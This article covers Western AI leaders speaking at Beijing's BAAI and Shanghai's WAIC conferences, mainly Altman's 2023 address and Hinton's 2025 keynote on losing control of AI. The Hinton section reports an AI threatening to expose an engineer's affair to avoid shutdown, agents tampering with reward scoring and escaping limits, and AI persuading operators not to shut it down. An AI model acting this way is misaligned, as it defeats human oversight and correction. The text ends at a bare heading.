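# Western AI leaders and researchers as speakers at Chinese AI conferences

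## The two conferences and how foreign guests take part

Since 2018, executives and scientists from Western countries have spoken at China's two best-known conferences on artificial intelligence (AI), one in Beijing and one in Shanghai. In June 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, addressed the Beijing conference by video link. OpenAI is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who had won the Nobel Prize in Physics the year before, travelled to Shanghai and spoke about AI escaping human control. Supporters think such appearances help two rival countries avoid a shared danger. Critics think they lend foreign prestige to the Chinese government's plans, and sceptics doubt that a speech changes much either way.

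Both conferences go back to the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's central government published in July 2017 and which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) traces the Shanghai event directly to that plan. Such plans set goals and leave ministries and cities to decide how to meet them. Beijing responded with a research institute that also holds a conference, while Shanghai created a conference with a trade fair attached.

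### The Beijing conference

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) was founded in November 2018. According to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), China's Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government set it up with backing from Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies including Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi. The head of the city's science commission listed four tasks for the wider programme that included BAAI. One was to make Beijing a global hub, partly by holding international AI summits, so a conference was part of the plan from the start.

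BAAI can fairly be called government-backed, though it describes itself as a non-profit research institute whose founding members are companies, universities and research institutes. Deng (2018) reported in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean* that BAAI opened under the direction of the Beijing city government and of Haidian, the district where it has its offices. According to VentureBeat, the Beijing government put 340 million yuan (about $53 million) into the academy in 2018 and 2019.

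The question began to matter abroad in March 2025, when the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars anyone from exporting controlled American goods or technology to the listed organisations without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) says BAAI was listed because it and another Beijing organisation had acquired or tried to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation. BAAI rejected this, calling itself a "private non-profit scientific research institution" in a statement quoted in ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. Cheng's *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (2025) reports that BAAI also pointed to its part in international dialogues on AI safety. BAAI's entry on the list covers exports and does not mention lectures. The Wire China (2025) nonetheless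 expected the listing to make international cooperation on AI's risks harder, and the listing gives an American company an obvious reason to hesitate before sending a speaker.

About 1,500 people attended BAAI's first conference in 2019, including more than 100 leading experts from China, the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the Netherlands, according to ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019). Jeff Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter and was then a doctoral student at Oxford, suspected that BAAI's contribution to technical research was mostly publicity, though he exempted its work on ethics and safety. That work included the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019, among the first guidelines on AI use from a Chinese organisation with government backing.

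The conference has grown a great deal since. In a press release carried by Barchart (2026), BAAI claimed that the eighth edition, in June 2026, drew more than 10,000 participants on site and over 5 million viewers online. It also said that 14 winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, had spoken at the conference over the years. Chinese observers have nicknamed it the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the television show that much of the country watches at the lunar new year. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* attributes the nickname to the line-up.

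Most of the speakers are researchers, joined by company founders and chief scientists, and the programme reflects their interests. In 2026 it ranged from world models (systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves) to AI agents, robots and AI safety (CGTN, 2026). In 2023 the organisers emphasised risks and ethics, and Altman's talk on that theme was about alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend.

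Officials also speak at the BAAI conference. Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, spoke at the opening in 2025, before keynotes by the Canada-based scientists Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025). A vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, gave a keynote at the 2023 conference. In CSIS's translation, *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, Wu credited ChatGPT, made by Altman's company, with leading a new industrial revolution. Later that year he led China's delegation to Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Foreigners who speak at BAAI are therefore addressing mainly scientists, but at an event that the science ministry follows closely.

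### The Shanghai conference

The Chinese state was prominent at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) from the start. When it opened on 17 September 2018, Li Qiang, then the Communist Party's secretary in Shanghai, read out a letter of congratulation from Xi Jinping, and Vice Premier Liu He gave a speech. *President Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018), from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, lists that year's sponsors as the national planning agency, the ministries of science and of industry, the internet regulator, two national academies and the Shanghai government. DigiChina put attendance above 170,000, while Yuan (2025), in *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange*, gave 72,000 guests. The two may have counted different things, since an event with a trade fair has many more visitors than delegates.

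Shanghai had its own aims for WAIC. The city's AI action plan for 2019–2021, which Thome quotes, called it a platform to "organize and gather global innovation resources". The conference took on a diplomatic role later. In 2024 the organisers added "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" to its name, and Li Qiang, by then premier, attended. He was the first official of that rank to do so, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and hosts forums at Chinese conferences. Li returned in 2025, and Xi attended in person in 2026. The Foreign Ministry was not among the sponsors in 2018, but Xinhua's *Shanghai enters "AI moment" with upcoming 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) listed it first among the hosts.

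Donghao Lansheng Group, the executive organiser, handles the practical work. The company is state-owned, and its only shareholder is the Shanghai government's asset commission, according to Lingua Sinica's *8th World Artificial Intelligence Conference*.

WAIC has three layers, and a foreign guest's experience depends heavily on which one they appear in. The top layer is the opening ceremony and the main forum, which Concordia AI treats as effectively one event, backed by several ministries. The second layer in 2025 was two plenary sessions. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading research institute, ran the one on scientific frontiers with a district government and an academic alliance. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, ran the one on development and safety.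 The bottom layer is more than a hundred smaller forums. Concordia AI classed 16 of them as AI safety and governance forums in 2025, one more than in 2024. A separate meeting of ministers and officials included more than 30 countries and international organisations.

WAIC also includes a trade fair. For 2026 the organisers expected over 1,100 exhibitors on more than 100,000 square metres, showing products from Huawei's computing systems to humanoid robots. A matchmaking service introduces sellers to buyers. Yuan, whose article is openly promotional, mentions more than 100 procurement groups and 200 purchasing lists for 2025. WAIC's claims about its online reach also call for caution. Thome repeats the organisers' figures of about 253 million viewers in 2020 and over 2 billion in 2024, but Yuan describes the 2020 figure as views, and one person can account for many views.

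The Beijing event is mainly a research meeting, though officials also attend, while WAIC in Shanghai is mainly a political and commercial event with researchers among its speakers. WAIC became somewhat more academic in 2026, when it added a research conference led by Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, with Sutton as international co-chair, according to Fudan University's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2026 to be Held in Shanghai* (2026). Its reviewers accepted 57 of 282 papers, a selective rate for the field, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role in the global AI* (2026). But the research conference is a small part of WAIC, which also issues declarations on global AI governance.

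### Ways of taking part

A talk by video, like Altman's, is the easiest option for the speaker because it requires no visa or flight. It reaches both the hall and the online audience, which at BAAI is far larger. But the speaker misses the dinners and corridor conversations where people get to know each other. Announcements do not always make clear whether a speaker attended in person. In 2026 BAAI specified that Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of modern cryptography, had come in person, but did not say whether Andrew Barto, who gave the other opening keynote, had done so.

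Guests who give a keynote in person, at least on WAIC's main stage, speak in front of senior officials. Hinton and Bengio both gave keynotes in the main forum in 2025, at a conference the premier had opened. Others joined panels or staged conversations, which are less formal and allow a Chinese counterpart to respond. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, spoke at the conference with Harry Shum, a former head of AI research at Microsoft, and the two agreed that China and the United States had to cooperate to keep AI under human control.

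Speakers on that stage, including Chinese ones, could talk bluntly about the dangers of AI. Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI three months earlier, warned that systems that run their own training could develop beyond what people can foresee or control. Specialists use the term "loss of control" for the risk that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an advanced AI system. A foreigner who raised this risk did not contradict the hosts, because Li Qiang had told the same conference that humanity should always control AI. The 2025 programme therefore does not show how the organisers would treat a guest who used the main stage to criticise Chinese policy.

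Whoever runs a session usually invites its speakers, and BAAI runs its own conference. The published lists of hosts for WAIC's main stage don't show which of them picks the speakers. But ministries and the city are in charge and a state-owned company organises the event, so an invitation carries the state's authority whoever signs it. The same is true of the 2025 safety plenary, where Huo Fupeng, an official of the planning agency, confirmed that institutions had founded CnAISDA with government support. Other WAIC sessions have more varied hosts, including Concordia AI, which holds its own AI Safety and Governance Forum there, UN agencies such as UNESCO, and the Fields Institute, a Canadian centre for mathematics. A Western scientist can therefore go to Shanghai as the guest of a small safety organisation, speak for an hour to specialists, and still appear under WAIC's banner.

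Other meetings in the same week are private. In 2025 Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. They used the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants share what was said but not who said it. People can speak more freely under the rule, but outsiders have little information for judging the discussions.

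Some of these private gatherings amount to Track II dialogue, meaning policy talks between private experts from different countries, without official negotiators. The best-known example in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which has brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. Its fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in the days before WAIC 2025, and Hinton, Bengio and Yao were among those who signed the resulting statement. Meeting around WAIC was convenient for IDAIS but not necessary. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reported that the group gathered in London in 2026.

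The Shanghai statement called for global red lines, with some means of verifying that everyone keeps to them. Red lines, a term that recurs whenever Chinese and Western experts discuss AI, are behaviours or capabilities that developers or states agree must never be allowed. Schmidt also proposed them from the main stage. That same week, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI used the term for thresholds in a voluntary framework for developers, which cover dangers such as help with biological weapons and AI systems that copy themselves. A speaker who reports agreement on red lines may mean either the global limits or the voluntary thresholds, and a company's own threshold does not bind governments.

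The most exclusive form of participation is a private meeting with officials. The public normally learns what was said from a readout, a short account the government publishes afterwards. Before WAIC 2025 opened, Hinton, Schmidt, Yao and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and one of the two dozen members of the Politburo. During the conference, Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. Both readouts mention safety, but as Concordia AI pointed out, neither specifies which risks the participants discussed. Chen was already familiar with the subject; as mayor of Beijing, he had attended the unveiling of BAAI in 2018.

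## Sam Altman's 2023 address to a Beijing conference

On the morning of 10 June 2023, Altman appeared on a large screen in a packed Beijing auditorium to open the BAAI conference's forum on AI safety and alignment. It was his first speech to a Chinese audience, according to Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), and he took questions afterwards. The forum began at 9 a.m., and Hinton gave the closing talk at 4:40 p.m. Sixth Tone later described the 2023 conference as the first to spend a full day on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

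### A video stop on a world tour

Altman addressed the Beijing conference partway through a tour of more than 20 countries. In May he had asked the US Senate to regulate AI. He had also co-written a blog post proposing an international body for advanced AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. When he spoke at University College London, people queued around the block for a 985-seat hall, and six young protesters wanted OpenAI to give up on AGI (Kahn, 2023). Three days after the Beijing talk, Altman told at least 1,000 people at Singapore Management University that he was travelling partly to escape the Silicon Valley bubble.

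Altman visited South Korea in person and, according to TechHQ's *OpenAI calls for collaboration with China on AI regulations*, called for coordinated international rules in Seoul on 9 June before meeting President Yoon Suk Yeol. Much of his Beijing address the next day therefore repeated his standard message that spring, to an audience that most American executives in his position would have found awkward.

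Altman's address was awkward because the US and Chinese governments were in a dispute over AI. Since October 2022, the United States had blocked China from buying the most advanced AI chips. Two companies under US sanctions, Huawei and the speech-recognition company iFlytek, also sent speakers to the conference. In 2019, the United States had accused iFlytek of helping the Chinese government monitor Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Eight days after Altman's talk, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken flew to Beijing for a trip he had postponed in February because of a Chinese surveillance balloon.

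China was meanwhile drafting rules that would make platforms responsible for what their AI systems produced and ban "politically sensitive" output. American observers mostly thought China was behind. According to ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*, the Wall Street Journal put the gap in generative AI at one to two years.

### What Altman asked for

Altman based his speech on a forecast that AGI systems might exceed human expertise in nearly every domain within ten years and could eventually out-produce some of the largest companies. He expected this to create shared wealth and raise living standards everywhere, provided that countries managed the risks together. He said the problems AI was already causing were serious and had most of the world's attention, but he was confident that people would solve them. He worried instead about more powerful systems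 still to come.

Altman appealed to history to argue that rivals should cooperate. He said that great powers have always had differences but have still found ways to work together on what mattered most, even in the worst periods. *OpenAI CEO calls for global cooperation on AI regulation* (2023), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that he used the IAEA as an example of the world coming together to oversee a dangerous technology.

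Altman asked governments to do two things, according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). The first was to set international norms and standards through an inclusive process, so that the same guidelines for using AGI applied in every country. The second was to build trust, "in a verifiable way", that everyone was developing powerful systems safely. He said he had no illusions that this would be easy.

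Verification was the most demanding thing Altman called for in the speech. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and count fuel rods, but an AI model is a file that its owner can copy or hide. A government that wants to check how a foreign company trained a model needs access to data centres or records that the company regards as secret. In June 2023 neither Washington nor Beijing had offered the other such access. Verifiable cooperation would therefore have required a great deal from both governments and from OpenAI, since inspectors would have to look at American laboratories as well as Chinese ones.

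Altman suggested starting with scientists, who could move before governments did. He wanted researchers to be more open about technical advances in AGI safety and to share what they learned more widely. He gave two examples from OpenAI: alignment work had made the responses of GPT-4, its newest model, fit human values better, and the company was exploring scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. This is meant for when a model's work is too long or difficult for a person to check unaided.

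The sharing had to respect intellectual property rights, however. That is an understandable condition for a company to set, but it leaves each laboratory to decide what counts as safety knowledge and what counts as a trade secret. The two are hard to separate because the methods that make a model follow its developers' intentions also make it a better product. OpenAI could have shared very little and still complied with the wording of the proposal.

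In the remark that most newspapers quoted, Altman said that "China has some of the best AI talent in the world" and that solving alignment for advanced systems was so difficult that it needed the best minds from everywhere. He added that he really hoped Chinese researchers would make great contributions. This is an argument from scarcity. If few people can do the work, and a failure in one country can hurt all the others, it makes no sense to leave out a large share of those who can help.

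In the question session, Altman gave a reason besides talent for involving many countries. He said developers need a lot more input to understand what users want in very different places and cultures. There is no single correct set of answers for a system to give, and in China the state insists on deciding some of them. Chinese researchers could still help make systems obey their operators without anyone agreeing on those answers, because a proof that a system will obey is equally useful in Beijing and San Francisco.

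### Open models and other questions

The audience had a particular reason to care about openness. The day before, BAAI had released its WuDao 3.0 family of models for anyone to download, including the Aquila language models, under a licence that allowed commercial use. BAAI's director, Huang Tiejun, said that large models were not a technology for any one company or institution to monopolise. (China Policy pointed out that BAAI had kept the training data to itself, so "open" had its limits there too.)

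Altman replied cautiously that OpenAI was discussing the release of more open models but had no particular model or date in mind. Zheng went further in the Bloomberg report *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*, writing that OpenAI planned to open more models as part of its work on safety. Two weeks earlier in London, Altman had said that stopping the open-source movement would be a real shame, but that global rules might make sense if somebody worked out how to build superintelligence. Taken together, these remarks suggest that he favoured openness for weaker systems and control for the strongest, a position that suited OpenAI's business of selling access to the strongest systems.

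He also said that OpenAI would try to build a GPT-5 at some point, "but not anytime soon", and that he hoped the company would one day return to robotics. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

### The headlines

Bloomberg's story opened with Altman's view that China should play a key role in shaping AI guardrails. Caixin Global's *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) carried the same story that day, and Li's *OpenAI CEO* repeated the opening nearly word for word for a Chinese industry site two days later. Inquirer's *China's help sought on development of AI safety guidelines* (2023) stretched the claim further, reporting that Altman had called on China to help develop safety regulations.

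In the remarks quoted in these stories, Altman praised Chinese researchers and invited them to work on a technical problem. Separately, he asked governments in general to agree on norms. The reporters combined the two and presented his invitation to scientists as an invitation to the Chinese state, but none of the quoted remarks is a request for China to help write rules.

The headlines had some basis. An inclusive process that produces the same guidelines for every country would have to include China, and Altman knew he was addressing a Beijing conference. But "China should help set the rules" suggests giving Beijing a say over American products, which he did not offer. The distinction matters when judging his later conduct, because a company can lobby against Chinese influence over AI rules and still want Chinese scientists to work on alignment.

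### The other Western speakers

ETCentric counts about a dozen prominent American and British participants at the conference, and China Policy counts more than 200 scholars and practitioners of all nationalities, some of whom took part online. The table lists the Western speakers whom Synced and Longport name.

| Speaker | Position in June 2023 | Subject or session |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | University of Toronto (emeritus); had recently left Google | Whether digital intelligence will overtake ours |
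| Yann LeCun | Meta; New York University | Machines that can reason and plan |
| Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | AI's dangers; dialogue with Andrew Yao |
| Max Tegmark | MIT; Future of Life Institute | Looking inside neural networks |
| Christopher Olah | Anthropic (co-founder) | Safety forum |
| Brian Christian | Author | Safety forum |
| David Holz | Midjourney (founder) | How image generators might fit into AGI |
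| Joseph Sifakis | Turing Award winner | Checking the properties of AI systems |
| Arieh Warshel | Nobel laureate in chemistry | AI in the study of catalysis |

Staff of Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Hugging Face and Stability AI also took part, as did researchers who developed well-known research models such as Google's T5. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, three American or British frontier labs, appeared on the same Chinese programme. The safety forum launched the Chinese edition of Christian's book on alignment.

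The speakers disagreed about the danger. Hinton told the audience that superintelligence might arrive much sooner than he once thought. He expected bad actors to use it to win wars and manipulate voters, but he was most afraid of deception. He said a system that is very good at deceiving people can get them to do whatever it wants, so it doesn't need a body or direct access to anything. He knew of no case where something controlled a thing much more intelligent than itself. His one comfort was that AI systems are built by people, so the systems may lack the competitive drives that evolution gave humans. He asked the young researchers in the audience to work out how to keep control, because he couldn't.

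Russell was nearly as worried. He thought AI could greatly improve life around the world or destroy civilisation, and he wanted companies to rethink how they develop it and governments to regulate them. Tegmark, whose institute had organised an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models, was more hopeful. He promoted mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Researchers can inspect and change every neuron and connection in an artificial network, whereas brain scientists can record only a limited number of neurons at once. Tegmark thought this work might eventually lead to systems guaranteed to be trustworthy.

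LeCun, speaking by video on the opening day, said that AI was nowhere near human-level intelligence and that language models were a dead end, according to a transcript in PingWest's *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023). These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has an independent probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at 1 per cent, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37 per cent of the time, and one of 500 tokens less than 1 per cent of the time. LeCun predicted that within five years nobody "in their right mind" would use such systems.

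The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. Three and a half years later, the leading models still generate text one token at a time, and they complete far longer tasks than they could in 2023. On this point, Altman's forecast has held up better than LeCun's.

LeCun's alternative was a machine that predicts the results of its actions and picks the actions with the lowest "cost". Engineers would build safety rules into the costs, and the machine could not ignore them. Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua professor who chaired the questions, asked what would happen if that part of the system did not work as specified. LeCun thought designing it would take careful engineering but be fairly straightforward, and he granted that some costs might have to be learned from training.

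That exchange is close to the main disagreement. Hinton and Russell doubted that anyone knew how to specify or train in goals that would stay safe once a system was much smarter than its designers. LeCun regarded this as ordinary engineering. Altman agreed with Hinton and Russell about how soon AGI might come and how hard alignment would be, but was optimistic about the outcome. If LeCun was right, the great powers had little need to negotiate over AGI in 2023. A Chinese official who followed both days could have cited a famous American scientist for or against negotiating.

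### How people received the speech

The speech was useful to Chinese state media as evidence that American business disagreed with American policy. Global Times put Altman's compliment about Chinese talent in its headline and reported his argument for cooperation at length, including his words about verification. It then quoted Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, on why cooperation was proving difficult. Wang blamed people in the United States for "hyping China threat" and called on some nations to give up "small courtyards and high walls", a reference to the American slogan for technology controls. Altman had blamed neither side. China Daily was still using the speech in July, when it likened a Chinese speaker's case against closed monopolies in AI to Altman's remarks in Beijing.

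Researchers and technology journalists in China responded warmly for other reasons. Synced reported resounding applause when Altman appeared on screen, and covered geopolitics briefly before turning to his views on scalable oversight and safety research. Some of his hosts had worried about AI safety for years. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces Huang Tiejun's writing on machines that surpass humans back to 2015, and Huang had signed the open letter calling for a pause. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China who was also on the forum's programme, had warned in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI while it was still rudimentary.

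A Logogram article suggests that some Chinese scientists may express this concern about safety to place themselves among the world's far-sighted experts. It doubts that they do so to fool foreigners, because most of what they say is in Chinese and for Chinese audiences. The article adds that BAAI has not produced much safety research, whatever Huang's views. *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, an announcement of a 2023 study by Concordia AI, listed the BAAI conference among the places where experts had discussed the risks in depth, but reported that Chinese laboratories were mostly passive about governing them. Concordia AI has an interest here, since its founder was on the forum's programme. The applause shows that the audience was keen to hear Altman, but it is little evidence of what the laboratories did next.

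Mainstream Western coverage was mostly neutral and treated the talk as news about US–China rivalry. Bloomberg found it notable because of the host, which Microsoft president Brad Smith had named as one of three leaders in AI. The Wall Street Journal described the conference as one of China's most prominent meeting places for Chinese and Western researchers. Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, was friendlier. Its *The better AI angels of our nature* (2023) said that technology leaders on both sides of the Pacific wanted more cooperation on AI, "not less".

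American critics of the tour focused more on Altman's motives than on China. An article on the site of GWU's IDDP, a George Washington University institute, described the Beijing call as "a bit of diplomacy" and suggested that Altman wanted guardrails "as long as the guardrails don't restrain his company too much". It also included the objection that licensing AI developers would strengthen the big companies. Altman had added to such suspicions in London by saying that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it passed a law that held companies responsible for how people used their systems. The criticism also applies to the Beijing speech, since he resisted a European law that was close and specific, while global norms were years away and would have placed no burden on OpenAI in 2023.

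### OpenAI and China since the speech

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China when Altman spoke, and it restricted access in Hong Kong. Chinese rules would have kept the service out in any case. People still used it. PingWest, for example, published a summary of LeCun's talk with a note that ChatGPT had written the summary.

In June 2024, a year after the speech, OpenAI closed some of these indirect routes. It told developers in China and other unsupported places that from 9 July it would block their access to its API, the connection through which other companies' software uses its models. Altman had never offered to sell to China, so the block did not break any promise from the speech. But it made the most advanced American models harder to study for the Chinese researchers he had asked for help with alignment.

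OpenAI followed up on the speech at least once. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva to talk about AI risks, first in July 2023, within weeks of the Beijing conference, and again in October. These meetings are the best evidence that Altman meant what he said about dialogue, though private talks fall short of the verifiable arrangements he had asked for.

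Altman's public language had changed by July 2024, when he wrote an essay for The Washington Post presenting the future of AI as a contest between a democratic version led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one. He wanted better security at American laboratories, more data centres and clearer rules on exports. Near the end, he wrote that global norms for AI safety would still require engagement with China. That idea had been central to his Beijing address, but he now wanted the United States to be ahead when talks began.

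OpenAI went further in its March 2025 advice to the White House on the AI action plan. Two months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. OpenAI called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, warned that the American lead was narrowing, and recommended that the United States and its closest partners keep out Chinese models that threatened privacy and security. In February 2026, OpenAI complained to a congressional committee on China that DeepSeek was training on the output of American models to copy their abilities.

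OpenAI took longer to release open models, and did so for a different reason. Altman was still hinting at them in the spring of 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. That August, 26 months after the question session in Beijing, OpenAI released two language models that anyone could download, its first since 2019. Chinese researchers could use them too, but Altman told CNBC that Chinese competition had weighed heavily in the decision, since otherwise most of the world would have built on Chinese open models. In the same interview he doubted that export controls on chips would work, so his views did not simply follow Washington's.

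On a narrow reading, this record does not contradict the speech. Altman asked for shared safety research and common norms, and a company can want both while refusing to serve Chinese customers and accusing a Chinese rival of copying. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons while they competed to build them, and Altman's speech made much the same point about great powers.

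Altman also asked countries to build trust. The Geneva meetings were consistent with the speech, but most of OpenAI's later conduct toward China was not. From 2024 onwards, OpenAI told the American government that Chinese AI was a threat to beat and, in part, to shut out. The change has an obvious commercial explanation. In June 2023, Chinese companies were a year or two behind and OpenAI lost nothing by praising their engineers, but by 2025 those engineers were taking its customers.

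## Geoffrey Hinton's 2025 visit to Shanghai

In his 2023 talk to the Beijing conference, Hinton asked young researchers to work out how people could keep control of machines smarter than themselves. In July 2025 he came to Shanghai with his own suggestion. He was 77 and had left Google two years earlier, so he no longer had a commercial employer. He has back trouble that makes sitting almost impossible. According to *WAIC 2025*, an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), he had not travelled for a long time because of the pain, but made an exception because he was alarmed about AI governance. The article slightly overstates how long he had gone without travelling, since he had collected his Nobel Prize in Stockholm seven months earlier.

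Concordia AI believes this was Hinton's first visit to China. IDAIS names him among the scientists who worked on its Beijing statement in March 2024, so he presumably joined that meeting remotely.

### The week in Shanghai

Hinton's visit began with the fourth IDAIS meeting, held privately from 22 to 25 July. A non-profit called the Safe AI Forum ran the meeting with Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Andrew Yao's research centre. The scientists discussed AI systems that deceive people and might escape human control. After the technical sessions, they took their joint statement, the Shanghai Consensus, to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

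On 24 July, Hinton and three other guests met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city and that the visitors praised Shanghai's progress in innovation, industry and governance. Concordia AI's account of the meeting includes more about safety. It reports that the visitors stressed that AI brought challenges as well as opportunities and that progress had to go together with safety. Both accounts attribute these remarks to the group, so it is unclear whether Hinton himself commented on Shanghai's industrial policy.

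Hinton made his main public appearances on 26 July, WAIC's first day. He gave a keynote in the main forum and held a conversation with Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, at the science plenary. He also took part in CnAISDA's three-hour safety plenary, where Chinese companies updated their voluntary safety commitments.

During the conference, Hinton met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, who told him that China attached great importance to both the development and the safety of AI. According to the ministry's readout, Hinton replied that AI carried several kinds of risk and "must remain under human control", but that it was also a promising area for global cooperation. The remark about control matches what Li Qiang had told the conference, but it fits less well with Hinton's keynote, in which he argued that people would not be able to control a much smarter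 AI for long. Hinton may have simplified his view when speaking to the minister, or the ministry may have simplified it in the readout.

### The argument of the keynote

Hinton called the keynote "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?" He had used the title at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and for the University of Bristol's Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture in June 2025. The Shanghai audience therefore heard his standard lecture, with an ending about international cooperation.

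Hinton first has to persuade people that language models understand anything, because many critics regard them as an elaborate form of autocomplete. He told the audience that people might themselves be large language models, according to *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025), from the Chinese technology site Pandaily. He explained the idea more fully that December in an interview with Zhao, the founder of the Chinese media company TMTPost (*Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, 2025). In his account, a model turns each word into a long list of numbers that stand for features of its meaning, then learns how the features of different words interact and uses those interactions to predict the next word. Predicting the first word of a good answer therefore requires understanding the question. Hinton thinks that people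 understand sentences in basically the same way.

If so, the important differences between people and machines are in the hardware. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023), the abstract for the earlier lecture, describes the trade-off. Digital computers use a lot of energy and must be manufactured very precisely, but many machines can run exactly the same model. The model is immortal in the sense that it outlives any machine that runs it. A brain uses far less power, but what it has learned depends on the peculiarities of its own cells and dies with them.

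Identical copies can also pool what they learn. A thousand copies of a model can each study different material, work out how their connection strengths should change, and average the changes, after which every copy has the benefit of everything the others studied. Companies already train models across many chips in roughly this way. People have to put their knowledge into words, and a spoken sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits of information, whereas a large model has hundreds of billions of connection strengths that its copies can update together. (The trick works only between copies of the same model. An American and a Chinese system with different designs cannot merge their knowledge like this.)

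Hinton then turned to agents, AI systems that act in the world by, for example, buying things online or negotiating with other systems. An agent with a complicated task has to be able to set itself intermediate goals, just as someone who wants to get to America must first get to an airport. Continuing to exist and gaining more control are useful steps for almost any task, so Hinton expects capable agents to seek both, even if nobody has programmed them to and without any malice.

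When he spoke, his evidence for this came mostly from tests. In the example he gave Zhao, an AI learned from emails that an engineer might shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. Researchers had built that scenario to provoke bad behaviour, so it shows that a model can act this way but not that models often do. Better evidence came in 2026, when AI agents escaped limits that OpenAI had set and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton has described agents breaking into another firm's systems to alter the code that scored their work. Because these agents were cheating to get a reward, their behaviour supports his point about control more than his point about survival.

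Hinton disagrees with the common argument that people could switch off a dangerous AI, because he thinks a much smarter one would talk its operators out of it. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025), a report for the Shanghai business outlet Yicai, quotes his comparison: people would be like three-year-olds and the AI like an adult, and "manipulating a three-year-old is very easy". The AI could do this just by talking to someone who listens, without access to machinery. It could tell whoever held the switch that using it would make the electricity fail and people starve.

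Hinton's argument is strongest if a single guard controls the shutdown button. A government could require several people to agree, or automate the shutdown so that nobody has to be convinced at the time. But people would have to write and maintain those rules, and the AI could try to persuade them too. If the electricity did depend on the AI, its argument for staying on would be partly true.

Hinton compared humanity's position with AI to keeping a tiger cub. A cub makes a cute pet, but its owner must be sure that it won't kill anyone when it grows up. The owner can either get rid of it or train it not to attack. With AI, Hinton said, "we have no way to eliminate it," mainly because it is too useful in medicine, education and science for every country to give it up. That leaves training, so he concluded that people have to raise AI to be good.

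Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. That estimate is not based on a calculation, and the argument in his keynote does not depend on it. The argument does assume that AI will become much more intelligent than people and that this intelligence will enable it to persuade almost anyone.

### A network of national institutes

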